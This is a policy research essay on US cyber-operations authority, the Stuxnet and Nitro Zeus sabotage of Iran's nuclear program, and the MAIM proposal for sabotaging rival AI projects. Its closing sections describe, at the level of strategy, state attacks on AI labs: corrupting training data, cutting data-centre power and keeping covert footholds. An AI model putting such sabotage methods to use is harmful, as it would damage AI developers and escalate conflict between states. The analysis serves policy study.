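Bolton wrote that some intelligence officials did not fully support NSPM-13 and that many at the CIA envied the Pentagon's new authority, which he attributed to a "long-standing, almost existential" tension between the CIA and the Pentagon. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that Trump had also signed a secret finding in 2018 giving the CIA more freedom to conduct its own cyber operations. If both accounts are right, the CIA disliked the Pentagon's gain in power but did not object to looser rules in general.

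### The 2022 review

In March 2022 CyberScoop reported that the Biden White House was reviewing NSPM-13 and might take back some of the authority Trump had delegated. A source familiar with the review said officials wanted to "regularize cyber operations." The source argued that, outside combat, commanders normally check with the White House before they attack, and that no other weapon was exempt from this check.

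The State Department's main demand concerned third-country notification, or whether and how to tell a government that the United States plans to disrupt a hostile server on its territory. The original NSPM-13 had largely kept the department from notifying those governments. State Department diplomats also thought the memorandum gave too little weight to human rights, foreign relations and the private companies whose equipment the operations used. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council told CyberScoop that several NATO allies, especially France, had objected to American operations and did not understand the limits on them.

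Michael Daniel, Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, proposed matching the level of review to the risk. More senior officials from more departments would review an operation if it was likely to anger another government, cause physical damage or set a precedent that rivals could copy. Christopher Painter, the State Department's top cyber diplomat under Obama, accepted that decisions had sometimes been slow but thought the Pentagon was partly responsible.

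The Pentagon's supporters worried more about speed than about notification. Corn told CyberScoop that notifying third countries was not always a problem, but that sending each case back to the National Security Council would defeat the purpose of delegation. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate aide, recalled that before 2018 the government had been too slow to fit cyber operations into its war plans. He had helped write the 2018 legislation, so he was partly defending his own work.

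Within days, on 4 April, Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, wrote to President Biden to defend NSPM-13. They wrote as co-chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel that Congress had created to recommend cyber policy and that had Montgomery as its executive director. According to CyberScoop's *Legislators rail against potential rollback of flexible DOD cyber powers* (2022), they argued that NSPM-13 had helped the Pentagon thwart Russian information operations in two elections. They warned that weakening it would make adversaries doubt that the United States was willing to use its cyber weapons.

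General Nakasone testified the next day. The transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations* (2022) shows that the senators' questions left him little to volunteer. Senator Mike Rounds asked whether it was fair to say that NSPM-13 had played an important role in protecting the 2018 and 2020 elections, and Nakasone agreed. When Rounds asked whether changing it might affect his ability to conduct operations, Nakasone replied that the command would adjust to any changes, but that significant ones "could affect what we need to do." King told him that substantial changes would be "a grave mistake." CyberScoop reported Nakasone as saying that a rollback would damage his mission, which was stronger than what he said.

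Rounds asked Nakasone how many cyber effects operations the command had conducted in the four or five years before NSPM-13. Nakasone said he knew of none before 2018, though he asked to check because the period was before his time in the job. But Glowing Symphony took place in 2016, and Nakasone had commanded the task force that ran it, according to The Defense Post. He may have been thinking only of operations against other states outside a war zone. Even so, senators who took his answer literally would have concluded that Obama's rules had stopped every operation, when the rules had delayed and narrowed at least one large operation.

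Nakasone was a little more open in the House that day, saying he had made his "military knowledge known" to senior officials about what NSPM-13 had meant to the command, according to The Record's *Around the horn with the head of U.S. Cyber Command*. This confirms that he argued for the memorandum's value inside the government, but not what he asked for. John Plumb, the defense secretary's incoming cyber adviser, testified beside him and also praised NSPM-13, but said it was reasonable for a new administration to review its predecessor's directives.

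By mid-May the departments had a tentative deal. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* reported that the State Department would get more say over third-country notification, and that both sides felt they had won something important. According to the Washington Post, the change would require the Pentagon to tell the State Department and the White House why it was going ahead over an objection.

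The State Department continued to press for more but largely failed. In November, CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon had kept key parts of its 2018 powers. The revised memorandum, which had gone to Biden for review, would require the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well before an operation and would let other departments object through a "documented dispute resolution process." One source said that the dispute was mainly over how far the State Department could block operations, and that it had moved in the Pentagon's favor.

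The war in Ukraine had helped Cyber Command's case for speed and flexibility. A source briefed on the talks said the command had "been able to notch a bunch of good wins" against Russian hackers, but outsiders cannot check that claim. The best-documented help was from a hunt-forward team that spent more than two months in Ukraine from late 2021, but the team was invited and so did not need the disputed powers. Nakasone said in June 2022 that the command had also conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine, but he did not describe them. The command therefore supplied much of the evidence about its own performance to the officials deciding how much freedom it should have.

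The 2022 fight meets two of the three tests of influence set out earlier. The State Department and the Pentagon wanted different things, and the result was closer to the Pentagon's position than to the White House's reported starting point. The third test is harder to establish, because King, Gallagher and Rounds all favored the existing rules, and a White House supporting Ukraine against Russia had its own reasons not to restrict Cyber Command. Nakasone was cautious in public, so it is also unclear how hard he pushed in private. The command probably helped to save its authority, with the help of strong allies and good timing. The dispute was about domestic procedure, and no rival government was offering the United States anything in return for accepting tighter rules.

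Lin thought the whole argument was badly framed, because the effects of a cyber operation can range from negligible to catastrophic. He wanted the policy to specify which operations need the president's approval, such as any that could affect a rival's control over its nuclear weapons.

### Ordering operations reduced

During the 2022 debate, Jason Healey told CyberScoop that there had to be "a political lever" so that a president about to meet Xi Jinping could tell Cyber Command to ease off for a while, even though persistent engagement calls for continuous pressure.

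A president who delegates approval can still stop cyber operations, since he can revoke the delegation at any time, but he has to know about them first. If the White House approves each operation, he can withhold approval when he wants restraint, but once the Pentagon has standing approval, someone has to notice that an operation already under way could spoil the negotiations. The advance notice that Biden's officials added in 2022 was useful for this reason, even though it left most of the Pentagon's authority intact.

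The reported 2025 pause is the closest thing to a public test. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, to stand down from all planning against Russia, including offensive operations. The order did not cover the NSA. The Record broke the story, according to Zero Day's *Did Trump Admin Order U.S. Cyber Command and CISA to Stand Down*. *Hegseth orders suspension of Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia* (Baldor and Klepper, 2025) cites an American official who confirmed the pause, and reports that it did not affect the CIA.

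Trump was trying to negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine at the time, which is the sort of situation Healey had in mind. But CBS News' *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has paused cyber offensive against Russia* cites two sources who said the order lacked specifics. The network could not establish how long the pause would last or how Cyber Command had interpreted the part about planning.

The Pentagon denied the reports on 4 March, saying that Hegseth had "neither canceled nor delayed any cyber operations" against malicious Russian targets and that there had been no stand-down order (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The reports and the first part of the denial could both be true if a brief halt to planning did not delay any scheduled operation, but the denial of a stand-down order contradicts the reports. That May, Representative Don Bacon, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cyber,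 said he had looked into the matter and found a one-day pause, which he called typical of negotiations.

Nobody at Cyber Command is publicly known to have resisted the order. Some officials did talk to reporters, perhaps hoping publicity would reverse it, but their names and motives are unknown. No public evidence connects the pause to Trump's firing of Haugh a month later. The open objections came from politicians and outside experts. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, called the timing suspect but allowed that there might be "justifiable reasons," according to a statement from the committee's Democrats.

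The episode suggests that a president can quickly scale back military cyber operations and that the command will obey. But the command lost little by obeying, because the pause was short, the teams kept their jobs and budgets, and the NSA could go on watching Russian networks and maintaining its access. An agreement that ended such operations for years would threaten all of these. The pause was also of little use in bargaining with Russia, because Russian officials could confirm it only through American press reports, which the Pentagon was denying.

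### Private companies under federal supervision

On 12 August 2026, Trump extended offensive operations beyond government staff. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a program in which vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to spy on or disrupt them. The administration cited figures, repeated by Infosecurity Magazine, showing that Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

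Suppose a foreign gang is extorting money from a chain of hospitals. Under a commercial agreement, the hospitals could pass what they know about the attack to a participating company. The company could then propose an operation, such as wiping the gang's servers, to a federal coordination center. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must consult each other and approve each operation in writing before the company acts. If the company accidentally accesses a computer in the United States, it must stop and report the mistake immediately.

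A company that acts without approval would still be breaking the law against computer intrusion, so this is not a right to "hack back." It is still unprecedented, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The government may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. The directors had 60 days to write detailed procedures, and a classified annex governs how they choose targets and avoid conflicts with the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

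The directors may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This list is much shorter than PPD-20's. An operation whose only effect was to embarrass an ally or cause serious economic harm might have needed Obama's personal approval in 2012, but two departmental officials can approve it under the new program. The public text also does not require notifying the country where a server is located, although the annex may.

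The program excludes foreign governments as targets but defines them narrowly. Officials must assume that a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows that it is part of one or works wholly under a government's direction. A gang that sometimes spies for Russian intelligence and otherwise steals for itself could therefore be a lawful target. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent researcher, warned that operations might damage state-linked systems and lead to a conflict between governments. Nick Carr, who led Microsoft's work on cybercrime intelligence for almost four years, was more worried about mistaken identity, because few organizations can reliably work out who is behind a criminal operation.

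The program could plausibly give companies a financial reason to support offensive operations, but this depends largely on how they are paid, which the public text does not explain. The administration partly intended this incentive. Its March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives" to disrupt hostile networks, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. Participating companies propose the operations, so they have a reason to find more targets and to describe them as urgent. A company that hires hackers for this work, and uses it to sell its services to banks and hospitals, would lose business if the government accepted an agreement restricting intrusions into foreign networks.

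Contractors already had such interests, since they have long supplied the NSA and Cyber Command with software flaws, tools and staff. The new program may also stay small. Mondaq points out that it gives companies no new legal protection, so they could face lawsuits that government employees would be protected from, and a large security firm with customers abroad may not want foreign governments to see it as part of the US government. There is no public evidence yet of participating companies lobbying against any limit.

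The program may have more effect inside the government. In 2016 the FBI, part of the Justice Department, wanted allies warned before Cyber Command entered their networks. In 2018 Bolton said Homeland Security was one of the departments holding the Pentagon back. Justice and Homeland Security now have their own offensive operations to approve and defend.

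## Cyber sabotage of Iran's nuclear program and the negotiations

From about 2008, American and Israeli agencies used malware to break machinery in Iran's nuclear program. In 2015 the United States and five other powers reached a deal with Iran that limited the program, while Israel's prime minister campaigned against it. This is the closest precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project and then negotiating limits on it. The agencies had staff, money and hard-won access at stake, so if carrying out sabotage makes an agency oppose agreements, this case should show some sign of it.

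### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas at supersonic speeds to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Power stations need uranium enriched to a few percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. In 2006 President George W. Bush had few good ways to stop this work. European governments disagreed about sanctions, and Bush's false claims about Iraqi weapons had damaged his credibility. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit in the military's Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in proposing a computer attack.

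Much of the public account of the operation, code-named Olympic Games, comes from anonymous officials whom Sanger interviewed for *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012; extracts reprinted in D'Ascanio 2015). The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection. The operation began with a small program placed in these computers to map how they worked. The NSA and an Israeli unit then wrote the worm that researchers later named Stuxnet, and American officials tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

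Inside Natanz, the worm recorded normal operations for weeks. It then sped the centrifuges up or slowed them down until some broke, while sending the control room signals that everything was fine. The planners hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own engineers. Sanger recalled in an interview with Michigan Public (2012) that one official had told him the aim was "to make them feel stupid."

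The attacks had destroyed little by the time Bush left office, but he urged Barack Obama to continue them, and Obama did. In the summer of 2010 the worm escaped on an engineer's computer and spread around the world. Obama asked his advisers whether to stop. They told him nobody knew how much Iran had learned and showed him evidence that the worm was still doing damage, so he continued the attacks. Much of that evidence presumably came from the agencies running them.

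### A thousand centrifuges and a disputed delay

Sanger's sources said that the last in a series of attacks that summer temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges Iran was running. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reached the same number using inspection reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which was about 12 percent of the 8,692 it had installed by then.

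The two accounts' dates differ by roughly six months or more, so either Iran lost about 1,000 machines twice or one of the dates is wrong. Footage from the inspectors' cameras supports the earlier date. Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that the cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment between late 2009 and the spring of 2010, and then hundreds of new machines arriving.

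Iranian centrifuges also broke for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and his colleagues that up to 10 percent could fail in a year, or about 430 machines in six months at a plant of that size. If Iran replaced 1,000 machines in that time, Stuxnet may have caused only a little over half of the losses.

The length of the delay is even less certain. The Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. But the plant's production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, around the time the machines were failing, though it stayed well below the centrifuges' design capacity. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes Jon Lindsay's judgment that Stuxnet caused at best a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment.

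Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage from Stuxnet "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she reasoned that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, while foreign governments believed it had suffered a major setback and let it progress quietly.

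A growing stockpile does not disprove the official estimate, because the stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet. Albright and Stricker wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered, but that the attack may have delayed the plant's expansion and the introduction of better centrifuges. Sanger thought that nobody would ever know what Iran would have built without the attack. This uncertainty helps supporters of continued sabotage, because critics cannot easily disprove a claim that it delayed Iran's program by two years.

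### Nitro Zeus and the plan for Fordo

Obama also wanted an alternative to full-scale war if diplomacy failed, or if Israel bombed Iran and drew the United States into the fighting. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) describes the resulting plan, called Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. At its height the planning involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. The NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit had to break into a vast number of Iranian networks and stay there, and Cyber Command would have carried out the attack. The planners warned that the attack could seriously affect civilians, and that a power grid is easier to turn off than to restart.

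Intelligence agencies planned a separate covert attack on Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. They intended to use a worm to destroy the electronics that powered and controlled the centrifuges. Work on the attack sped up in 2012 and 2013 as Iran filled the plant with centrifuges.

The government set the Fordo plan aside after Iran slowed its enrichment during the negotiations, and it shelved Nitro Zeus after Iran met its first obligations under the 2015 deal. Mazzetti and Sanger reported no objection from the NSA or Cyber Command. But the agencies gave up little, because a later president could revive a shelved plan. Mazzetti and Sanger also did not report that anyone had removed the hidden programs from Iranian networks, where the agencies could also use them to monitor Iran.

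The deal did not restrict hacking, so American agencies never had to accept a ban on their own work. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, keep enrichment below 4 percent for 15 years and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. An annex offered Iran training in protecting its nuclear sites against sabotage. At a Senate hearing in July 2015, Senator Marco Rubio asked whether this would oblige the United States to help Iran resist an Israeli cyberattack, and Obama's officials told him it would not.

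### The American intelligence chiefs

The most senior American intelligence officials defended the deal or expressed confidence in its verification. CIA Director John Brennan told a Harvard audience in April 2015 that people who said the deal gave Iran a path to a bomb were being "wholly disingenuous," The Harvard Crimson reported. AP's *US officials say they can tell if Iran is cheating on deal* (2015) reported that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expected "far better insight" into the industrial side of Iran's program. Government Executive's *Spy Chief Calls Iran Deal Workable, Commits to Transparency* (2015) reported that he was also "pretty confident" American agencies could check the inspectors' findings from their own sources.

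An agreement with inspections can give these agencies more intelligence work even if it reduces their role in sabotage. Under the deal, international inspectors would follow Iran's uranium from the mine to the waste dump, which Brennan considered important for intelligence gathering, according to the Iran Times. The agencies also had to check Iran's compliance, and Defense One's *US Spy Chief 'Pretty Confident' He'll Know If Iran Cheats* (2015) reports that they had developed special tools for this. Admiral Rogers, the NSA's director, said that Iranian hackers had directed fewer attacks at the United States since negotiations picked up in 2014, according to The Register's *Iranian hackers ease off on US after friendly nuke chats, says NSA* (2015).

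All three men worked for a president who wanted the deal, and would have found it hard to keep their jobs if they had opposed it publicly. The record under the next president, Donald Trump, who had promised to dismantle or revise the deal, is more informative. Brennan said in November 2016 that he wanted the incoming team to understand "what the reality is," according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). Mike Pompeo, Trump's choice to replace Brennan at the CIA, was already a vocal critic of the deal.

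Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. The following January, Gina Haspel, Pompeo's successor as CIA director, told senators that Iran was technically still complying, and Trump responded that perhaps intelligence officials should go back to school. The policy reversed when the president changed, while the agencies continued to report that Iran was keeping to the deal's terms, so by the third test of influence, the president made the difference.

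### The split in Israel

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu campaigned against the deal, including in a speech to the US Congress in March 2015. Not all of his security chiefs shared his view, though one chief's position is still disputed.

In January 2015 Tamir Pardo, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met visiting American senators. Congress was considering a bill to impose new sanctions on Iran if the talks did not produce a deal by June. Secretary of State John Kerry said a senior Israeli intelligence official had warned that more sanctions would be like "throwing a grenade into the process." The Forward's *At Odds Over Iran, Netanyahu Tried To Nix Mossad Briefing* cites a report in Time that Netanyahu had tried to cancel the meeting because of Mossad's warnings about the bill.

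Berman's *Contradicting Kerry, Mossad denies it opposes new Iran sanctions* reports that Mossad issued a rare public denial. Mossad acknowledged that Pardo had spoken of a grenade, but said he meant a temporary crisis that would lead to new talks on better terms. It added that he opposed the deal then under negotiation. Both accounts came from interested parties, since Kerry wanted the bill to fail and Mossad answers directly to the prime minister, who supported it. John Barrasso, one of the visiting senators, said that Israeli officials did not have "a uniform view."

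The army's chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, was more open to the deal once it was in force. In *The Challenges Facing the Israel Defense Forces, 2015–2016*, Eisenkot (2016) called it a strategic turning point with many risks but also opportunities. He expected Iran to try to comply, according to World Israel News, whereas Pardo's successor at Mossad, Yossi Cohen, had said the deal made the region more dangerous.

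Mossad reportedly ran much of Israel's sabotage in Iran, so this contrast fits the idea that carrying out sabotage makes an agency oppose a deal. But the army has its own hackers in Unit 8200, and the army's chief still saw advantages in the agreement. The army would also have had to fight any war that diplomacy prevented. Cohen had been Netanyahu's national security adviser before he moved to Mossad, so his views may have come from the prime minister's office rather than Mossad.

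By 2021 the serving chiefs' views were closer to Netanyahu's. Aviv Kohavi, Eisenkot's successor, pressed American officials about "the shortcomings of the current nuclear agreement," according to the International Crisis Group. Eisenkot, by then retired, called Trump's withdrawal a strategic mistake that had freed Iran from "certain shackles," according to Israel Hayom's *US withdrawal from nuclear deal was 'strategic mistake,' says former IDF chief* (2022). He could speak more freely than a serving officer, but he entered politics later that year as an opponent of Netanyahu. Kohavi and Eisenkot had led the same army with much the same mission but took different views, although Iran's program had also advanced considerably between their terms.

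### The April 2021 attack on Natanz

On 6 April 2021, diplomats began talks in Vienna on reviving the nuclear deal. Five days later, an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* notes that officials and news reports gave conflicting accounts of the cause and the damage. It concludes that the attackers probably wanted to wreck the centrifuges, which can break when they lose power. Albright and his colleagues explained in 2010 that a centrifuge's rotor can become unbalanced if it slows down with gas still inside.

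Israel did not publicly claim the attack. Israeli media attributed it to Mossad and at first described it as a cyberattack. The New York Times cited American and Israeli intelligence officials who said Israel had played a role. Iran blamed Israel, and the White House said the United States had not been involved. The Times also cited two officials who described a large explosion that destroyed the plant's internal power system, so the attackers seem to have relied on explosives, whether or not they also used malware.

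Whether Israel meant to disrupt the talks is harder to establish. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Israel wanted revenge for Iran's progress toward getting sanctions lifted. The timing supports him, and Netanyahu openly opposed a return to the deal. But attackers usually need months to get explosives into a guarded plant, so the planning probably began before anyone had set a date for the talks. An explosion in July 2020, when no such talks were under way, had already destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Iran had also started new centrifuges there the day before the blackout, which gave Israel another reason to act. Still, a government that only wanted to slow enrichment could have waited a few weeks to avoid embarrassing American diplomats.

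The talks resumed on 15 April and continued, with long breaks, into 2022 without restoring the deal. Iran's response on enrichment was much more damaging. On 13 April it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, up from 20 percent, and it began three days later. By the time uranium reaches 60 percent, most of the work of producing bomb material is done. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the attack, although Iran may also have wanted to pressure the negotiators. Iran took similar steps after other attacks that it blamed on Israel.

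| Date | Attack | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Explosion at the Natanz centrifuge assembly plant | Began building a replacement in the nearby mountains |
| November 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear scientist | Passed a law requiring 20 percent enrichment and less access for inspectors |
| April 2021 | Explosion and blackout at Natanz | Began enriching to 60 percent |
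| June 2021 | Attack on a centrifuge workshop in Karaj | Kept inspectors from replacing their cameras there until December |

Iran had other reasons for these steps, above all the American sanctions that returned in 2018. But if sabotage even partly caused them, it left negotiators with less time and inspectors with less access.

No public evidence shows that Mossad attacked Natanz to protect its own mission. Such an operation would normally need the prime minister's approval, and Netanyahu had fought the deal for years. If he approved the attack to spoil the talks, the agency was carrying out his government's policy. An agency that opposed a deal for its own reasons would more likely argue against a prime minister who wanted one, or continue its operations without telling him. A government can replace a disobedient agency chief or give the agency other work, but neither would help if the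 prime minister himself opposed the deal.

The Biden administration wanted to restore the deal, but Israel was not a party to the talks and had its own means of sabotage. The attack also showed that Iran had to consider what Israel might do even if it trusted Washington, a problem the United States could not solve by controlling its own agencies.

### The strikes of June 2025

Trump's second administration negotiated with Iran in the spring of 2025. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the sixth round of talks was due to begin in Oman, using aircraft and also drones that Mossad had smuggled into Iran. The round did not take place. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordo and a third site near Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the organizations that had supported the strike.

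American intelligence agencies had not made a public case for war. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Trump said in June that she was wrong. As in 2018, he acted against the public assessment of his intelligence agencies, and in Israel Netanyahu again made the decision to attack.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors could no longer check where the material was. American intelligence thus lost much of what remained of the insight Clapper had expected from the 2015 deal.

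### Missing records

The advice Obama received when his government set aside the Fordo plan is still secret, and so is what Mossad told Netanyahu before April 2021. The public statements all come from agency chiefs, who depend on political leaders for their jobs. The people who wrote the worm or maintained access to Iranian networks had the most to lose from a deal, but nobody has published their views.

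Israel also never had a prime minister who wanted the deal while Mossad opposed it, which would have been the most useful comparison. Naftali Bennett, who replaced Netanyahu in June 2021, opposed reviving the deal as well. In the United States, the NSA and Cyber Command still had Russia, China and other targets after 2015, so the Iran deal never threatened their budgets or their reason to exist. Their acceptance of it is therefore weak evidence of how an agency would respond to an agreement that ended its main mission.

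## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects

The best-known proposal is to sabotage AI projects much as the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that states would disable a rival's AI project before it could give the rival dominance over them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data.

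The paper *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. A government with sole control of such a system might develop weapons its rivals could not counter, and perhaps even neutralize their nuclear forces. Rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this might not attempt the project. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

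Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the argument as a forecast that countries will stop such projects by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. But they recommend that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, so an agency that followed their advice would have to prepare for sabotage even if the argument is only a forecast.

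*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, but MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so a saboteur has to be able to reach the project whenever it becomes dangerous.

### From espionage to physical attack

Intelligence agencies would act first by secretly finding out what a rival is building and where. Later steps would be more destructive and harder to hide.

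| Step | Example | What the agency needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a laboratory's internal messages | Access to employees' phones or office software |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data so that the finished model performs badly | Access to the training systems, or a recruited insider |
| Overt cyberattack | Shutting down a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant | Access to industrial controls, and tools built for them |
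| Physical attack | Bombing a data center | Its location, layout and power supply |

Hendrycks and colleagues want more cyber options partly so that leaders will not have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. They also point out that training a large model is unpredictable, so engineers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary bug. The planners of Stuxnet similarly hoped that engineers at Natanz would mistake sabotage for ordinary malfunctions.

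But if the engineers do blame a bug, the attack does not serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it cannot trace an attack, but this is true only if the government suspects sabotage. They also want states to show growing alarm through limited attacks, each of which could expose the access that made it possible. An agency would therefore need separate footholds for warnings and for an attack that stops the project.

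Shutting down a power plant in peacetime would also be hard to reconcile with the 2015 United Nations norm on critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the threat of sabotage as self-defense because they think a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. The norm covers only damage that violates international law, so a government that accepted their view could claim to comply with the norm.

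### Detection, dispersal and escalation

Before sabotaging a project, an agency has to recognize that it is dangerous. The proposal's main threshold is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research on their own and build their successors. Companies already use AI to assist their researchers, so the shift to full automation could be gradual. Satellite photographs of a data center cannot show whether people or AI systems are designing the next model.

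Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, warned that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This defends the proposal, but the agency would still need sources inside the laboratory to know when the threshold was near.

A government could also disperse its project. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and a trained model is a set of files that engineers can copy. Developers also save copies during training, so an attacker who crashes the system may set them back only hours or days. A longer delay would require damaging equipment that is slow to replace, or corrupting the model so gradually that the saved copies are corrupted too. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects still need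 billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in sites too large and hot to bury easily. This makes the sites easier to find, but an agency might still have to get into several of them at once.

The risk of escalation depends partly on the quality of the agency's intelligence. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warned that a government might attack too early because it had misjudged a rival's progress. They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival, since the rival would lose about as much by abandoning its project as by losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful even if it failed to deter the rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

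That protection could eventually make the hackers less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, perhaps because AI improved surveillance of their staff and systems, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Their proposal would put the NSA in an awkward position, because Congress has told it to write guidance on defending American AI against theft and sabotage. Laboratories also need to keep criminals out, which is hard to do while remaining open to a foreign intelligence service.

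### What the mission would require

An AI sabotage mission would be a standing task to disable or delay a rival state's advanced AI project. It would need a permanent organization, because the agency would have to start breaking in before analysts raised the alarm. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 first spent at least six months inside the electricity companies' networks.

Maintaining access would be the largest continuing job. If defenders found half of an agency's footholds each year, to use an illustrative rate, an agency with one foothold would have an even chance of losing it within a year. An agency with four that relied on different flaws and passwords would have about a 6 percent chance of losing them all, but it would still have to replace two in an average year. The actual rate of loss could be higher, because laboratories also replace hardware and rewrite software,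 and defenders now use AI to find flaws quickly.

To sabotage a rival AI project, an agency would need analysts who understand how companies train advanced models and can read the target country's language. They would have to tell an important advance from an exaggerated internal report, predict what a change to the training code would do, and estimate the delay after an attack. Analysts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program, even though inspectors were counting the centrifuges. Nobody inspects AI laboratories in this way, so the agency's own analysts might be the only people who could tell whether the sabotage had worked.

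An agency would have to tailor its tools to each target. American officials tested Stuxnet on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered. To test an attack on a training system, the agency would want a small copy with the same kind of chips and control software, and would have to update the copy whenever the rival changed its equipment. Keeping attacks ready for laboratories, cooling systems and power supplies would require several specialist teams. Nitro Zeus, the plan to disable much of Iran's infrastructure, involved thousands of people at its height. A mission against a few AI companies could need far fewer people, but its targets would change faster.

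How much authority the agency needs depends on how fast a dangerous project could advance. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If they are right, a president could approve each attack after hearing from other departments. If Abecassis is right, the president would have to delegate the decision in advance, perhaps under a procedure like NSPM-13. The agency would then collect the intelligence, judge whether the rival had crossed the line and carry out the attack, with little time for anyone else to check its reasoning.

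Hendrycks and colleagues also propose inspections, including some by AI systems that could check a data center's activity without revealing company secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja expect verification eventually to "supplement" spying and sabotage, and they want the threat of sabotage to help enforce agreements. The agency would probably keep its mission under such an agreement.

### The public record

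The main public accounts of how American cyber agencies are handling AI describe no mission to sabotage rival AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja write that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already the "mandate" of intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. This plausibly describes the agencies' general powers, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite no order, budget or unit for targeting AI projects.

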